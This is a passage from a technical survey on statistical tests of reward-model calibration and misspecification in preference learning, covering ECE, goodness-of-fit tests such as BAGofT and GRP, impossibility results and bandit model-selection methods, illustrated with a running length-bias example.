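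Makur and Singh's test of the single-reward model uses the same idea, but it multiplies errors from repeated judgments of one pair. T-Cal multiplies errors from different pairs with similar predictions, so it can run on data with one judgment per pair, but positive and negative errors at the same prediction cancel. T-Cal also assumes that predictions vary continuously, so a model that always predicts 0.5 should be tested with an ordinary binomial test instead. In the running example, with pair types drawn at random and the longer response first, the outcomes have exactly the same distribution as fair coin flips. A 5% test would therefore reject at most 5% of the time, even with a billion comparisons.

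Lee and colleagues show that, without the correction for bias, the statistic can be lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. They also prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the calibration error can be any continuous function of the prediction, because the error could alternate too rapidly for a finite sample to show.

If there is a limit on how steeply the error can change, the best number of bins grows as n^(2/5) and the smallest detectable error shrinks as n^(−2/5). Ten times the data cuts the smallest detectable error by a factor of about 2.5. An analyst rarely knows how smooth the error is, so an adaptive version of the test uses 2, 4, 8 and more bins, with a stricter threshold for each. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by simulating outcomes from the model's predictions.

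Lee and colleagues' results for image classifiers show that a small ECE doesn't establish calibration. After recalibration by isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from old predictions to new ones, one network had an ECE of 0.62% and failed their test. Another had an ECE of 1.13% and passed. They point out that passing doesn't establish calibration either, because the sample may have been too small to show an error.

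### Recalibration can hide the symptom

Temperature scaling, the usual treatment for a miscalibrated model, divides every reward difference by a positive number T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out comparisons. This changes the model's confidence but not which response it ranks higher.

The earlier collector who sampled only length 1 against length 0 got θ = 1. On an equal mix of all three pairs, this model predicts 0.731 for the one-step pairs and 0.881 for the two-step pair. The longer response wins half the time in both bins, so the ECE is 0.28, which is large enough to notice easily. Temperature scaling makes T as large as the software allows. At T = 100 the ECE is about 0.003, and the reliability diagram looks excellent. The model still ranks length 2 first, so picking the highest-reward response gives the wrong answer both before and after recalibration.

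Recalibration affects the trained policy if the developer uses the reward for further training. Dividing all rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying the penalty β by T, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy. This limits the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't correct the ranking.

More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, can correct a wrong link because they fit a new curve from the reward difference to the probability. If judges follow Thurstone's model and the reward class is correct, this may be the only correction needed. But a method that uses only the predicted probability must give all pairs with the same prediction the same new probability. It can therefore remove the part of the approximation error due to miscalibration, but not the part due to differences in the true probability among pairs with the same prediction.

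### Measured calibration of reward models

Anthropic published calibration curves for its preference models in 2022. Later studies cover newer models, but their results are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Study and model | Test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ*, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters | RewardBench | below 10% |
| *WildReward*, after recalibration | RM-Bench Normal | 2.76% |
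| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, baseline | RewardBench | 26.72% |
| The same study, trained model | RewardBench | 10.62% |
| The same study, with further fine-tuning | RewardBench | 5.18% |

*RewardUQ* trained its models on UltraFeedback and tested four ways of estimating uncertainty. The smaller model's predictions clustered near 0.5, and it was slightly overconfident when they were further from 0.5. The researchers had already discarded settings with an ECE above 5% on UltraFeedback's validation data, so the good calibration partly results from selection.

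*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, reports ECE after Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the score differences. The paper fits these on half of the test data and measures ECE on the other half. A low ECE therefore means that a simple curve can turn the scores into accurate confidence levels, but the original scores may still have been miscalibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead measures the calibration of predicted quality tiers (bad, normal and good). Its accuracy rose from 69.56% for the baseline to 90.90% for the best model as ECE fell.

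Thies and colleagues evaluated the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four rewards into the probability that each response was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

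All four studies compare predictions with a single fixed label per item instead of repeated judgments. Single labels are enough to estimate an average frequency, but benchmark labels often record which answer is correct, not how often judges would choose it. In the running example, the true reward gives length 1 a 73.1% chance of beating length 0. A benchmark that always listed length 1 as correct would make this reward look underconfident by 27 percentage points, even though it models the judges exactly. Repeated judgments would show the 73.1% directly. Thies and colleagues mention work by Halpern and others in 2025 that aims to match the distribution of annotators' choices, but it uses an ensemble of reward functions instead of a single one.

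### Confidence under perturbed inputs

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's confidence drops when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For each labeled pair, it computes the probability the model assigns to the labeled winner before and after the change. Under the null hypothesis, the change has no systematic effect, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the resulting t-statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

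The researchers tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten kinds of change. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant username, and five changed the responses, for example by using synonyms, adding length or translating them. After adjusting for multiple tests, they found that translation significantly reduced confidence in 22 of the models on the chat questions, and synonyms did so in 20. The effects were much smaller on mathematics and code questions.

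These drops predicted problems in training. Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train policies, once with ordinary inputs and once with perturbed ones. GPT-5 judged the comparisons between the two policies. The larger a reward model's drop in confidence, the worse its perturbed policy did against its ordinary one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The ten reward models came from the two ends of the risk scale, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

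The audit compares a fitted model only with itself, not with new human choices. As with answer length in the previous section, a large network can almost certainly represent a reward that ignores an irrelevant username, so a drop in confidence isn't evidence that the reward class is too small.

In the running example, the audit would favor the wrong model. Suppose a perturbation adds one unit of length to both responses, so that lengths of 1 and 0 become 2 and 1. The best linear reward gives the original winner a 0.5 probability of winning before and after, so it passes. Under the true reward, that probability falls from 0.731 to 0.269, and the audit flags a serious vulnerability. The judges would have changed their minds too, but the audit still uses the original label.

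## How do goodness-of-fit tests work when each pair is judged once?

If judges see each pair only once, testing a reward class is a binary regression problem. The input is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome y is 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. For a linear class this is an ordinary logistic regression, so existing tests for logistic regression apply. Tests that need repeated judgments compare a prediction with the win rate for that pair. With single judgments, analysts have to pool different pairs, and the result depends heavily on which pairs they pool.

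A small change to the running example gives data in which each pair is judged once. Suppose every comparison comes from a different prompt, and the two responses have lengths 1 and 0, 2 and 1, or 2 and 0, with the three types equally common. No pair repeats, though many pairs have the same lengths.

### Why the classical tests fail

Take a pair with m judgments, of which the first response wins w, and let p̂ be the fitted probability that it wins. Pearson's statistic adds up

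(w − m·p̂)² / (m·p̂(1 − p̂))

over the pairs. If the model is correct and every m is large, the total follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus the number of fitted weights. The deviance test uses the same reference distribution. Its statistic is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted model and a saturated model, which has a free probability for every pair.

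Both approximations break down when m is small, as Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in their review of earlier tests in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*. With m = 1, the tests can give no information about fit. Suppose the fitted θ in the running example is 0, so that every prediction is 0.5. Each term of Pearson's statistic is then 0.25/0.25 = 1 whichever response won, and the total is n. The deviance is 2n·log 2, or 1.386n, again for any labels. With 300 comparisons and one fitted weight, the 5% critical value is about 340, so Pearson's test does not reject the model (300) but the deviance test does (416).

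The deviance has this defect at every value of θ. When each pair has one judgment, the saturated model gives every observed label a probability of 1 and has a log-likelihood of 0, so the deviance is

D = −2 Σ [yᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)].

Let η̂ᵢ = log(p̂ᵢ/(1 − p̂ᵢ)) be the fitted reward difference. The bracket equals yᵢη̂ᵢ + log(1 − p̂ᵢ). At the maximum of the likelihood, multiplying all the rewards by a common factor cannot improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to that factor is zero:

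Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)·η̂ᵢ = 0.

We can therefore replace yᵢ by p̂ᵢ in the formula for D, which gives

D = −2 Σ [p̂ᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)] = 2 Σ H(p̂ᵢ).

The deviance D is twice the total entropy of the model's predictions. It depends on the labels only through the fitted values, so it measures how confident the model's predictions are and gives no further information about whether the model is right. The average training loss, D/2n, always equals what the expected loss would be if the predicted probabilities were true.

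This derivation assumes only that the rewards can be rescaled, so it also applies to a reward network with a linear last layer, provided training stops where the gradient is zero and nothing penalizes or caps the weights.

Pearson's statistic is easier to correct. If the true probability p is known, each term has mean 1 and variance (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)), whereas the chi-squared approximation assumes a variance of 2. Osius and Rojek (1992) and Farrington (1996) derived normal approximations for such sparse data. These can't help in the running example, where p̂ = 0.5 makes the statistic constant.

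### Grouping by predicted probability

In 1980 Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed sorting the observations by predicted probability, dividing them into equal-sized groups, and comparing observed with expected wins in each group. Grouping restores the large counts that a chi-squared approximation needs. The test is also a calibration check and has the same weakness as other calibration checks. Janková and colleagues cite a 1991 criticism by le Cessie and van Houwelingen that the test has little power when the errors occur among observations with equal predictions, which can easily happen if the model omits a quadratic term.

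In the running example all the predictions are equal, so the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic stays near zero however many comparisons the analyst collects.

Even when predictions differ, most of the misfit can cancel within groups formed by prediction. In the earlier variant where 1 against 0 is twice as common as each of the other pairs, the model's predictions for one-step and two-step pairs differ slightly. For 400 new comparisons whose win rates match the true probabilities, grouping by prediction gives a statistic of 4.1, below the 5% critical value of 6.0 for two groups. Grouping by pair type gives 61, above the critical value of 7.8 for three groups.

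Tsiatis suggested in 1980 forming the groups from the inputs instead of the predictions. This is the same idea as checking calibration within chosen sets of pairs. Janková and colleagues note that different partitions of the inputs can lead to quite different conclusions.

### Smoothed residuals, and what counts as an input

Le Cessie and van Houwelingen avoided fixed groups by replacing each residual, y − p̂, with a weighted average of itself and the residuals of nearby observations. If the model is correct, neighboring residuals are unrelated, so averaging shrinks them toward zero. The average stays large when the model is wrong over a whole region, because the residuals there share a sign.

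With preference data, whether two pairs count as "nearby" depends on which inputs the test receives. Standard software for fitting a linear reward by logistic regression receives only the difference between the two feature vectors. In the running example, the difference in length is 1 or 2, and the longer response wins half the time in both cases, so θ = 0 is exactly correct as a regression on the length difference. A test that receives only this difference cannot detect the misspecification, whether it uses groups, smoothing or another method, because its null hypothesis is true. The analyst has to supply the lengths of both responses. Residuals then average +0.231 for 1 against 0 and −0.231 for 2 against 1, and smoothing keeps the two comparisons separate.

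Smoothing also requires pairs with similar feature vectors. When those vectors have thousands of features, hardly any two pairs are close, so smoothing is a poor choice for language-model embeddings.

### Predicting the residuals

A flexible learner can take over the job of finding the pattern. If the model is correct, nothing about a pair predicts whether its residual will be positive or negative. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, built tests for linear regression on this principle, using a measure of how well a second regression predicts the residuals and finding critical values by simulation. Their simulation works because, under a correct linear model with normal noise, the scaled residuals hardly depend on the unknown weights. Janková and colleagues found no equivalent for logistic regression and constructed a different test, the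 generalized residual prediction (GRP) test:

1. Split the data into a main part and an auxiliary part, and fit the model to each.
2. On the auxiliary part, train a flexible method to predict the residuals. They use a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
3. Apply the forest to the main part, and remove from its predictions whatever the model's own features can explain.
4. Scale the result to a vector w of length 1, and compute T = Σ wᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ = (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)/√(p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)) is the Pearson residual in the main part.

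Under the null hypothesis, T is approximately standard normal, so a 5% test rejects when T exceeds 1.645. This reference distribution doesn't depend on the forest because w is chosen without using the main labels. Even when the model is correct, its fitted weights contain estimation error, which shifts the residuals along the model's own features. Step 3 makes w nearly orthogonal to those features so that this error has little effect on T.

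If the model is wrong, the mean of T is the sum of wᵢ times the standardized error in each prediction, so power depends on how well the forest has learned the errors. In the running example, a perfect w gives T a mean of 0.377√n, so about 40 comparisons in the main part would be enough to reject the model 80% of the time. A real forest would need both lengths as inputs and many auxiliary comparisons to get close to that w.

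Janková and colleagues simulated 300 observations with ten features and left a squared feature or a product of features out of the fitted model. They compared their GRP test with two versions of Hosmer–Lemeshow and a test based on the sum of squared residuals. All four tests controlled false rejections, and the GRP test had much more power in most scenarios.

Janková and colleagues also treat the case of more features than observations. With at least as many features as comparisons, a linear class usually places no restrictions on the sampled pairs, so they assume sparsity and test whether a model with few nonzero weights fits. Their approximation requires the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the number of features to be small relative to √n. For 4,096 features and half of HH-RLHF, that means well under 30 nonzero weights. Developers have no particular reason to think that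 a reward is sparse in a language model's features, so a rejection could mean only that the reward isn't sparse.

### BAGofT

*Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?* (Zhang, Ding and Yang, 2019) presents the binary adaptive goodness-of-fit test (BAGofT), which combines a flexible learner with grouping. The test works with any method that outputs probabilities, so the analyst can apply it to a reward network as well as to a linear head.

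The analyst splits the comparisons into a training part of size n₁ and a test part of size n₂, and fits the reward model to the training part. The analyst then trains a random forest to predict the reward model's Pearson residuals on the training part. The forest can use any information about the pair, including features that the reward model lacks.

The forest's predictions define the groups. For each K up to √n₂, the analyst cuts the range of predictions into K intervals with equal numbers of training comparisons and calculates a misfit statistic, B_K, on the training part. The analyst then chooses the K with the largest increase from B_(K−1) to B_K. The grouping separates pairs that the model seems to underrate from pairs that it seems to overrate, so their errors don't cancel.

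The test part then gives the final statistic,

T = Σ_k (Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ))² / Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ),

where the inner sums run over the test comparisons in group k. If the model is correct, each group contributes roughly the square of a standard normal variable, and T follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. Nothing comes off for fitted weights, because the fit used other data. The groups may depend on the training labels in any way at all, and even on the test inputs, but not on the test labels. An analyst can therefore try many groupings on the training part without correcting for multiple tests.

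In the running example, suppose the forest separates the three types of pair and the test part holds 100 of each. If the win rates equal the true probabilities, the residuals sum to 23.1 for 1 against 0, −23.1 for 2 against 1 and 0 for 2 against 0. The denominator is 25 in each group, so T = 21.35 + 21.35 + 0 = 42.7. This exceeds 7.8, the 5% critical value with three degrees of freedom, so the test rejects. Putting all the pairs in one group would give T = 0, because the residuals cancel.

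With roughly 75 test comparisons, 25 of each type, BAGofT would reject 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend using 5√n of the n comparisons for testing, so 75 test comparisons require 225 in total. That is close to the 220 that the split likelihood-ratio test needs, but it assumes that the forest finds the right groups from the 150 training comparisons. The likelihood-ratio test also has an exact guarantee, while BAGofT's chi-squared reference distribution is an approximation.

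### Why the test part must be small

A correct model fitted to finite data makes small errors, and a large enough test part will detect them. If the predictions are off by about r, the errors add something of order n₂r² to T. Zhang and colleagues also let the number of groups grow, and their proof requires K²n₂r² to vanish. Each group must hold many more than n₂^(2/3) comparisons, so K stays below n₂^(1/3), and the requirement becomes

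n₂ much smaller than r^(−6/5).

For a model with a fixed number of weights, r is of order 1/√n₁, so n₂ must be much smaller than n₁^(3/5). With 100,000 training comparisons, n₂ must be much smaller than 1,000, so nearly all the data goes into the fit. Zhang and colleagues observe that choosing the better of two methods by cross-validation requires the opposite, with more data for testing than for fitting.

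The theorem treats the number of weights as fixed while the data grow, so it may be unreliable for large linear heads. With 4,096 weights, 100,000 training comparisons and preference probabilities near 0.5, a typical prediction is off by about 0.1 even if the class is correct. That is large compared with the running example's largest error, which is only 0.231.

The p-value also depends on which random split is used. Zhang and colleagues average it over 10 to 20 splits, but the average no longer has a known distribution. They estimate that distribution by simulating new labels from the fitted probabilities and repeating the whole procedure. Twenty splits and 100 simulated datasets would take about 2,000 fits, which is easy with a linear head but not feasible with a large reward network.

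### BAGofT on simulated and real data

Zhang and colleagues compared BAGofT with the GRP test on 800 simulated observations with 500 features, five of which affected the outcome directly. The fitted model was a lasso logistic regression, which uses a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It omitted either the product of two features or the square of one.

| Omitted term | Coefficient | BAGofT rejects | GRP rejects |
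|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Product | 1 | 52% | 4% |
| Product | 2 | 100% | 79% |
| Square | 0.5 | 32% | 0% |
| Square | 1 | 96% | 61% |

Each figure comes from 100 repetitions. The GRP test never rejected a correct model, so it was probably too cautious in this setting. BAGofT benefited from a screening step, in which Zhang and colleagues kept only the five features most strongly related to the residuals before training the forest. In a companion simulation that tested a model of the five relevant features, dropping this step cut the rejection rate for a missing product term from 61% to 8% at a coefficient of 1, and from 100% to 19% at a coefficient of 2. An analyst who trained the forest on thousands of embedding features without screening them could easily miss a serious fault.

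The forest can also help identify why a model fits poorly. Zhang and colleagues used data from 1,309 people to predict Alzheimer's disease from seven summary measures of micro-RNA. BAGofT gave a p-value of 0, while Hosmer–Lemeshow gave 0.42, le Cessie and van Houwelingen's test 0.26 and the GRP test 0.17. The forest relied most on a ninth measure that the model lacked. After they added that measure, BAGofT no longer rejected the model.

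The image experiments resemble reward modeling more closely. One tested a neural network with a single hidden neuron on 500 pictures of trousers and 500 of blouses from Fashion MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images. BAGofT gave a p-value of 0 whether the training part held 90%, 75% or 50% of the data. The pixels that mattered most to the forest were in the gap between the trouser legs.

The other experiment used 628 lung scans, 339 of them from patients with COVID-19. A pretrained network turned each scan into 1,000 features, and small classifiers learned from those features, much as a reward head learns from a frozen encoder. XGBoost, one of the methods, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

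| Classifier | p-value with 90%, 75%, 50% training | Accuracy with 90%, 75%, 50% training |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 1 neuron | 0.03, 0.00, 0.00 | 71%, 70%, 69% |
| Network, 7 neurons | 0.62, 1.00, 0.32 | 72%, 71%, 70% |
| XGBoost, 10 trees | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 65%, 65%, 64% |
| XGBoost, 500 trees | 1.00, 0.25, 0.60 | 72%, 72%, 70% |

BAGofT rejects the one-neuron network at every split, even though it is only one percentage point less accurate than the seven-neuron network, a difference that a developer comparing accuracies would hardly notice. The passes are weaker evidence than the rejections, because a test set with 10% of the data has only about 63 scans.

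### The null hypothesis for a neural network

For a linear class, BAGofT's null hypothesis is that some θ reproduces the preference probabilities. A neural network's class is usually so large that it is uninteresting to test whether it contains the true probabilities, and training may not find the best member. Zhang and colleagues therefore test the whole procedure that turns data into predictions. Their null hypothesis is that the largest error in any predicted probability shrinks at least as fast as a stated rate, r_n, as the data grow. Under the alternative, the error shrinks more slowly than r_n, or not at all, on some set of inputs that keeps a fixed share of the probability.

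A rejection then means that the network isn't learning fast enough, which could be because its class excludes the true reward or because the true reward is hard to learn. One of their simulations shows the second case. It used 500 observations from a smooth function of four inputs and a network with hidden layers of 80 and 5 neurons. BAGofT usually rejected the network when 50% or 75% of the data was used for training, but not when 90% was. A network of that size can presumably approximate the function well, so a shortage of training data is the likelier explanation for the rejections.

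Nobody knows the rate for a real network, so Zhang and colleagues suggest running the test three times, with 90%, 75% and 50% of the data used for training. If the test never rejects, the procedure learns quickly. If it rejects only at 50%, or at 50% and 75%, the procedure learns more slowly but probably already has enough data. Rejection at all three splits indicates a systematic defect. In the running example, a linear class should fail at all three splits, and a class with length² should pass them, given enough comparisons.

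These readings are rules of thumb. The theory requires extremely small test parts when learning is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a network with more than 46 inputs, the test size n₂ grows roughly as n₁^0.24, where n₁ is the number of training comparisons. For 100,000 training comparisons, n₁^0.24 is about 16, though the theory doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. With a 10% test part, about 10,000 comparisons, a rejection could easily reflect ordinary estimation error.

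Overfitting causes a further problem. If a network has memorized its training labels, its training residuals are near zero, and a forest trained on them learns nothing about where the network fails. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect severe cases to show up as inflated variance in the test part. A developer could also set aside a separate part of the data for the forest, since the theory only requires that the forest not use the test labels.

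### No test detects every misfit

All these methods find some faults and miss others. If no pair repeats, no test can find every fault. For any test and any number of comparisons, there are judges who contradict the reward class completely but whom the test almost never detects.

Suppose that each pair has zero probability of being sampled, and that a test rejects at most 5% of the time when a particular member of the class generates the judgments. Let p(x) be the probability, under that member, that the first response in pair x is preferred.

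1. Divide the possible pairs into M cells, each equally likely to be sampled.
2. For each cell, draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and never change it.
3. Imagine judges who prefer the first response of pair x if the u of its cell is at most p(x), and the second response otherwise. They never choose at random. Shown the same pair again, they would always give the same answer.
4. Sample n pairs. The probability that any two fall in the same cell is at most n²/(2M). If no two do, each judgment depends on a different u, so the judgments are independent and the first response of x wins with probability p(x). That is exactly how the member of the class would generate them.

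Averaged over the draws of u, the test therefore rejects these judges at most 5% + n²/(2M) of the time. At least one draw must have a rejection rate no higher than this average, and that draw defines a fixed rule that the test fails to detect. With 1,000 comparisons and a billion cells, the probability of detection is at most 5.05%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because for any n, a large enough M keeps the bound close to 5%.

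The rule assigns each pair 0 or 1, switching between them so finely that the share of ones in any ordinary region matches the null model. For the linear class with θ = 0, each response wins in about half the pairs. The judgments look like coin flips, but all of them are predictable in principle. The class's approximation error is then 0.693 nats, its entire loss, compared with 0.074 nats in the original running example.

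The argument also limits what an analyst can claim after a test has passed. Without repeated judgments of the same pair or further assumptions, the expected held-out log loss is the tightest upper bound on the approximation error, because the judges' entropy could be zero.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a result about confidence intervals using a very similar construction, in which the label probabilities are fixed in advance on a long list of sampled points. Suppose a method gives an interval for the probability of a positive label, and the interval contains the true probability 95% of the time for every possible distribution of the data. If no input repeats, the interval must also contain the label itself, which is 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If both labels are equally likely in every comparison, the average interval length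 must therefore be at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. If the true probabilities all lie between 0.269 and 0.731, as in the running example, the minimum is about 0.91. Neither minimum depends on n, so even unlimited data could not bring the average length below it.

### What repeats and smoothness change

Text is discrete, so a dataset can contain the same pair twice by chance. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed that how much this helps depends on M, the effective number of distinct inputs, which is roughly how many inputs account for most of the probability. If M is far above n², repeats almost never happen and Barber's limit stands. If M is far below n², interval widths can shrink to zero, at a rate of order M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). This can happen even when M is larger than n and most inputs never appear in the data.

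If 10,000 comparisons are drawn at random from a million equally likely pairs, there will be about 50 coincidences, in which two comparisons use the same pair. Lee and Barber's method uses only inputs that appear at least twice. It takes the squared gap between the average label and the prediction and corrects it for noise, much as Makur and Singh do for repeated judgments. But if the collector never sends out the same pair twice, there are no coincidences at any sample size.

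Judging a few pairs twice fixes this. The judges in the proof always agree with themselves, whereas independent coin flips agree half the time. If five pairs are judged twice, coin flips agree on all five with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. A test that rejects the coin-flip model when all five agree will always detect these judges from ten judgments, which is impossible even with a billion judgments if each pair is judged only once.

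The other option is to assume that preference probabilities change only gradually with some known features. This rules out the judges in the proof, whose preferences flip between neighboring cells, and makes it legitimate to pool similar pairs. Lee and Barber recall the standard result that with d features and a known degree of smoothness β, intervals can shrink as n^(−β/(2β+d)). Like the rates for deep reward models, this is very slow for realistic embeddings. With β = 2 and 768 features, a thousand times more data narrows the intervals by less than 2%. When the smoothness is unknown, no method can achieve the best rate for whatever smoothness the data have. An analyst can also test against one specific alternative, such as a reward that includes length². This test has ordinary power against that alternative but offers no assurance about others.

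Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for length or politeness, but much less safe for correctness. Two answers to an arithmetic problem can differ in one digit, have nearly identical positions in an encoder's feature space, and get opposite verdicts from every judge.

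## What do model-selection methods from bandits and reinforcement learning add?

An analyst who suspects that a reward class lacks one particular feature, such as length², can easily test for it. But if the missing features could be among thousands from a language model's encoder, fitting the larger class can take more comparisons than anyone has collected. Work on bandits shows that an analyst can estimate how much a larger linear class would improve the fit before there is enough data to learn that class.

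In a contextual bandit, a learner repeatedly observes a context, chooses one of K actions and receives a noisy reward for that action alone. The context could be a prompt and the actions candidate responses. Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best action. Realizability here means that the learner's class contains the function that gives the expected reward of every action in every context. The learner observes rewards directly, so no link function is involved.

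With d features and T rounds, the lowest achievable regret is of order √(dT), so the smallest adequate class is best. If the class is too small, the learner may keep choosing the wrong actions forever. Model-selection methods are designed to perform about as well as a learner that knew the right class from the start.

### Measuring the signal before learning the weights

Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, asked how to estimate how well the best linear predictor would do from too few samples to find it. Suppose sample i has a feature vector xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the d features are uncorrelated, and the features and label all have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictor then has weights β = E[yx] and explains a share ‖β‖² of the label's variance.

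Learning β takes a number of samples proportional to d. To estimate ‖β‖² alone, Kong and Valiant average

yᵢ·yⱼ·(xᵢ·xⱼ)

over all pairs of different samples. The two samples are independent, so the expected product is E[yx]·E[yx] = ‖β‖². Leaving out the products of a sample with itself removes the upward bias, as it does in Makur and Singh's test.

About √d samples are enough to estimate ‖β‖² because it is a single number. With 4,096 features, 1,000 samples and labels that are pure noise, the average of yᵢxᵢ should be a vector of zeros, but each coordinate has a variance of 1/1,000, so the vector's squared length is about 4.1. Since ‖β‖² cannot exceed 1, this vector is useless as an estimate of β. But the errors in the 4,096 coordinates largely cancel in the average of products, so its standard error is only √(2d)/n, or about 0.09.

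Kong and Valiant prove that their estimate of the unexplained variance, 1 − ‖β‖², has an error of order √(d + n)/n. The label can depend on the features in any way, as long as the fourth moments are bounded. With fewer than order √d samples, no method can reliably distinguish pure noise from an almost noiseless linear signal.

This rate assumes that the analyst has rescaled the features using their known covariance matrix Σ. Estimating Σ requires only unlabeled inputs, but at least on the order of d of them. If Σ is unknown, products of two samples estimate βᵀΣ²β, whereas the explained variance is βᵀΣβ. Chains of three or more samples estimate the same expression with higher powers of Σ, and a weighted sum of these estimates can approximate βᵀΣβ.

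The rate is slower, however. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d^(1−√ε) samples, or d^(1−1/log(1/ε)) if no direction has much less variance than the others. For an error of 0.01, the first rate is d^0.9, which is hardly fewer samples than learning the weights takes. Kong and Valiant prove that both rates are the best possible. Without a limit on the size of the covariance and the weights, no method can distinguish an exactly linear label from pure noise with fewer than a constant times d samples, because the signal can lie in directions where the features barely vary.

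One of Kong and Valiant's experiments resembles a choice between reward features. They predicted critics' scores for 150,000 wines from the tasting notes. A linear model using the first 20 words could explain about 30% of the variance, and a linear model using products of the vectors for pairs of words could explain about 53%. They describe their estimates of these limits from small samples as promising, although they had first used the unlabeled notes to rescale the features.

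### ModCB

*Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) turned this idea into a test of whether a class is too small. Its algorithm, ModCB, takes a sequence of nested linear classes, each with more features than the last. It assumes that at least one of these classes contains the true reward function, but the user doesn't need to know which.

Take a smaller class with features φ₁ and a larger one with features φ₂, and let β₁ and β₂ be the weights that minimize the expected squared error in each. The square loss gap is

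G = average of (β₂·φ₂ − β₁·φ₁)².

G is 0 if the smaller class contains the true function, because both classes then make the same predictions, and positive if only the larger class contains it. To estimate G, EstimateResidual, the test inside ModCB, applies a linear transformation that removes what the smaller class explains, then averages products over pairs of samples.

The estimate of G has a margin of error of order √d/n, where d is the number of features in the larger class, plus at most half of G. Fitting both classes and comparing their predictions would give an error of order d/n. Kong and Valiant's bound also contains a term of order 1/√n, which remains even with very few features. Foster and colleagues avoid that term by estimating the gap between two losses instead of a single loss.

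ModCB works as follows:

1. Begin with the smallest class.
2. In round t, choose an action at random with probability (K/t)^κ, where κ is a constant between 1/4 and 1/3. Otherwise, choose an action with a standard bandit algorithm that uses the current class.
3. Apply EstimateResidual to the rounds with random actions, comparing the current class with every larger one.
4. If the estimated gap is large enough to rule out G = 0 for some larger class, switch to the smallest such class and restart the bandit algorithm.

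The bandit algorithm in step 2 must not rely on realizability, because the current class may be wrong. Without the random actions, a policy fitted to the wrong class would determine which evidence the test receives. With two actions and κ = 1/3, ModCB chooses at random in about 4,100 of the first 100,000 rounds.

Let d* be the number of features in the smallest class that contains the truth. Foster and colleagues prove regret bounds of order T^(2/3)·d*^(1/3) for κ = 1/3 and T^(3/4) + √(T·d*) for κ = 1/4. With a million rounds and d* = 1,000, these bounds are 100,000 and about 63,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner who knew the class would have regret of about 32,000. The bounds depend only logarithmically on the size of the largest class.

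The bounds get worse as the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance approaches zero, which happens when some features are nearly redundant. Foster and colleagues call it an important open question whether model selection is possible without a condition of this kind. Near-redundancy is hard to avoid among thousands of features from a language model.

### From rewards to comparisons

Neither Kong and Valiant nor Foster and colleagues discuss preferences, and no one seems to have published a version of their estimators for reward classes. The adaptation below is inferred from their theorems.

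Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, and let y be +1 if the judge preferred the first and −1 otherwise. Feature differences are already standard inputs. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), for example, tracks the differences between preferred and rejected responses when choosing which responses to compare next.

Putting the two responses in random order gives x and y a mean of 0, as Kong and Valiant's theorem requires, and y always has a variance of 1. The estimate doesn't depend on the order, because swapping the responses changes the sign of both x and y, so yx is always the winner's features minus the loser's. Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, so the analyst should leave out products between them.

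The covariance of the feature differences depends only on the responses, so a developer can estimate it without collecting preference judgments. They can generate as many response pairs as their computing resources allow and use them to rescale the features. The √d rate may therefore be more realistic here than in medicine, where each additional input is another patient.

In the running example, the class that is linear in length explains none of the variance in y. Adding length² raises the explained share to 14.2%, so G = 0.142. Suppose the larger class has 4,096 features, including length and length². By a rough calculation, about 1,600 comparisons would be enough to detect the gap 80% of the time, although that is too few to learn 4,096 weights. A gap of 0.01 would take about 22,500 comparisons, still far fewer than HH-RLHF contains.

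The unexplained variance of a single class doesn't show whether that class is adequate. Even when the class includes length², 85.8% of the variance remains unexplained, all of it because the judges are noisy. As with held-out loss, the noise cancels only when we take the difference between two classes.

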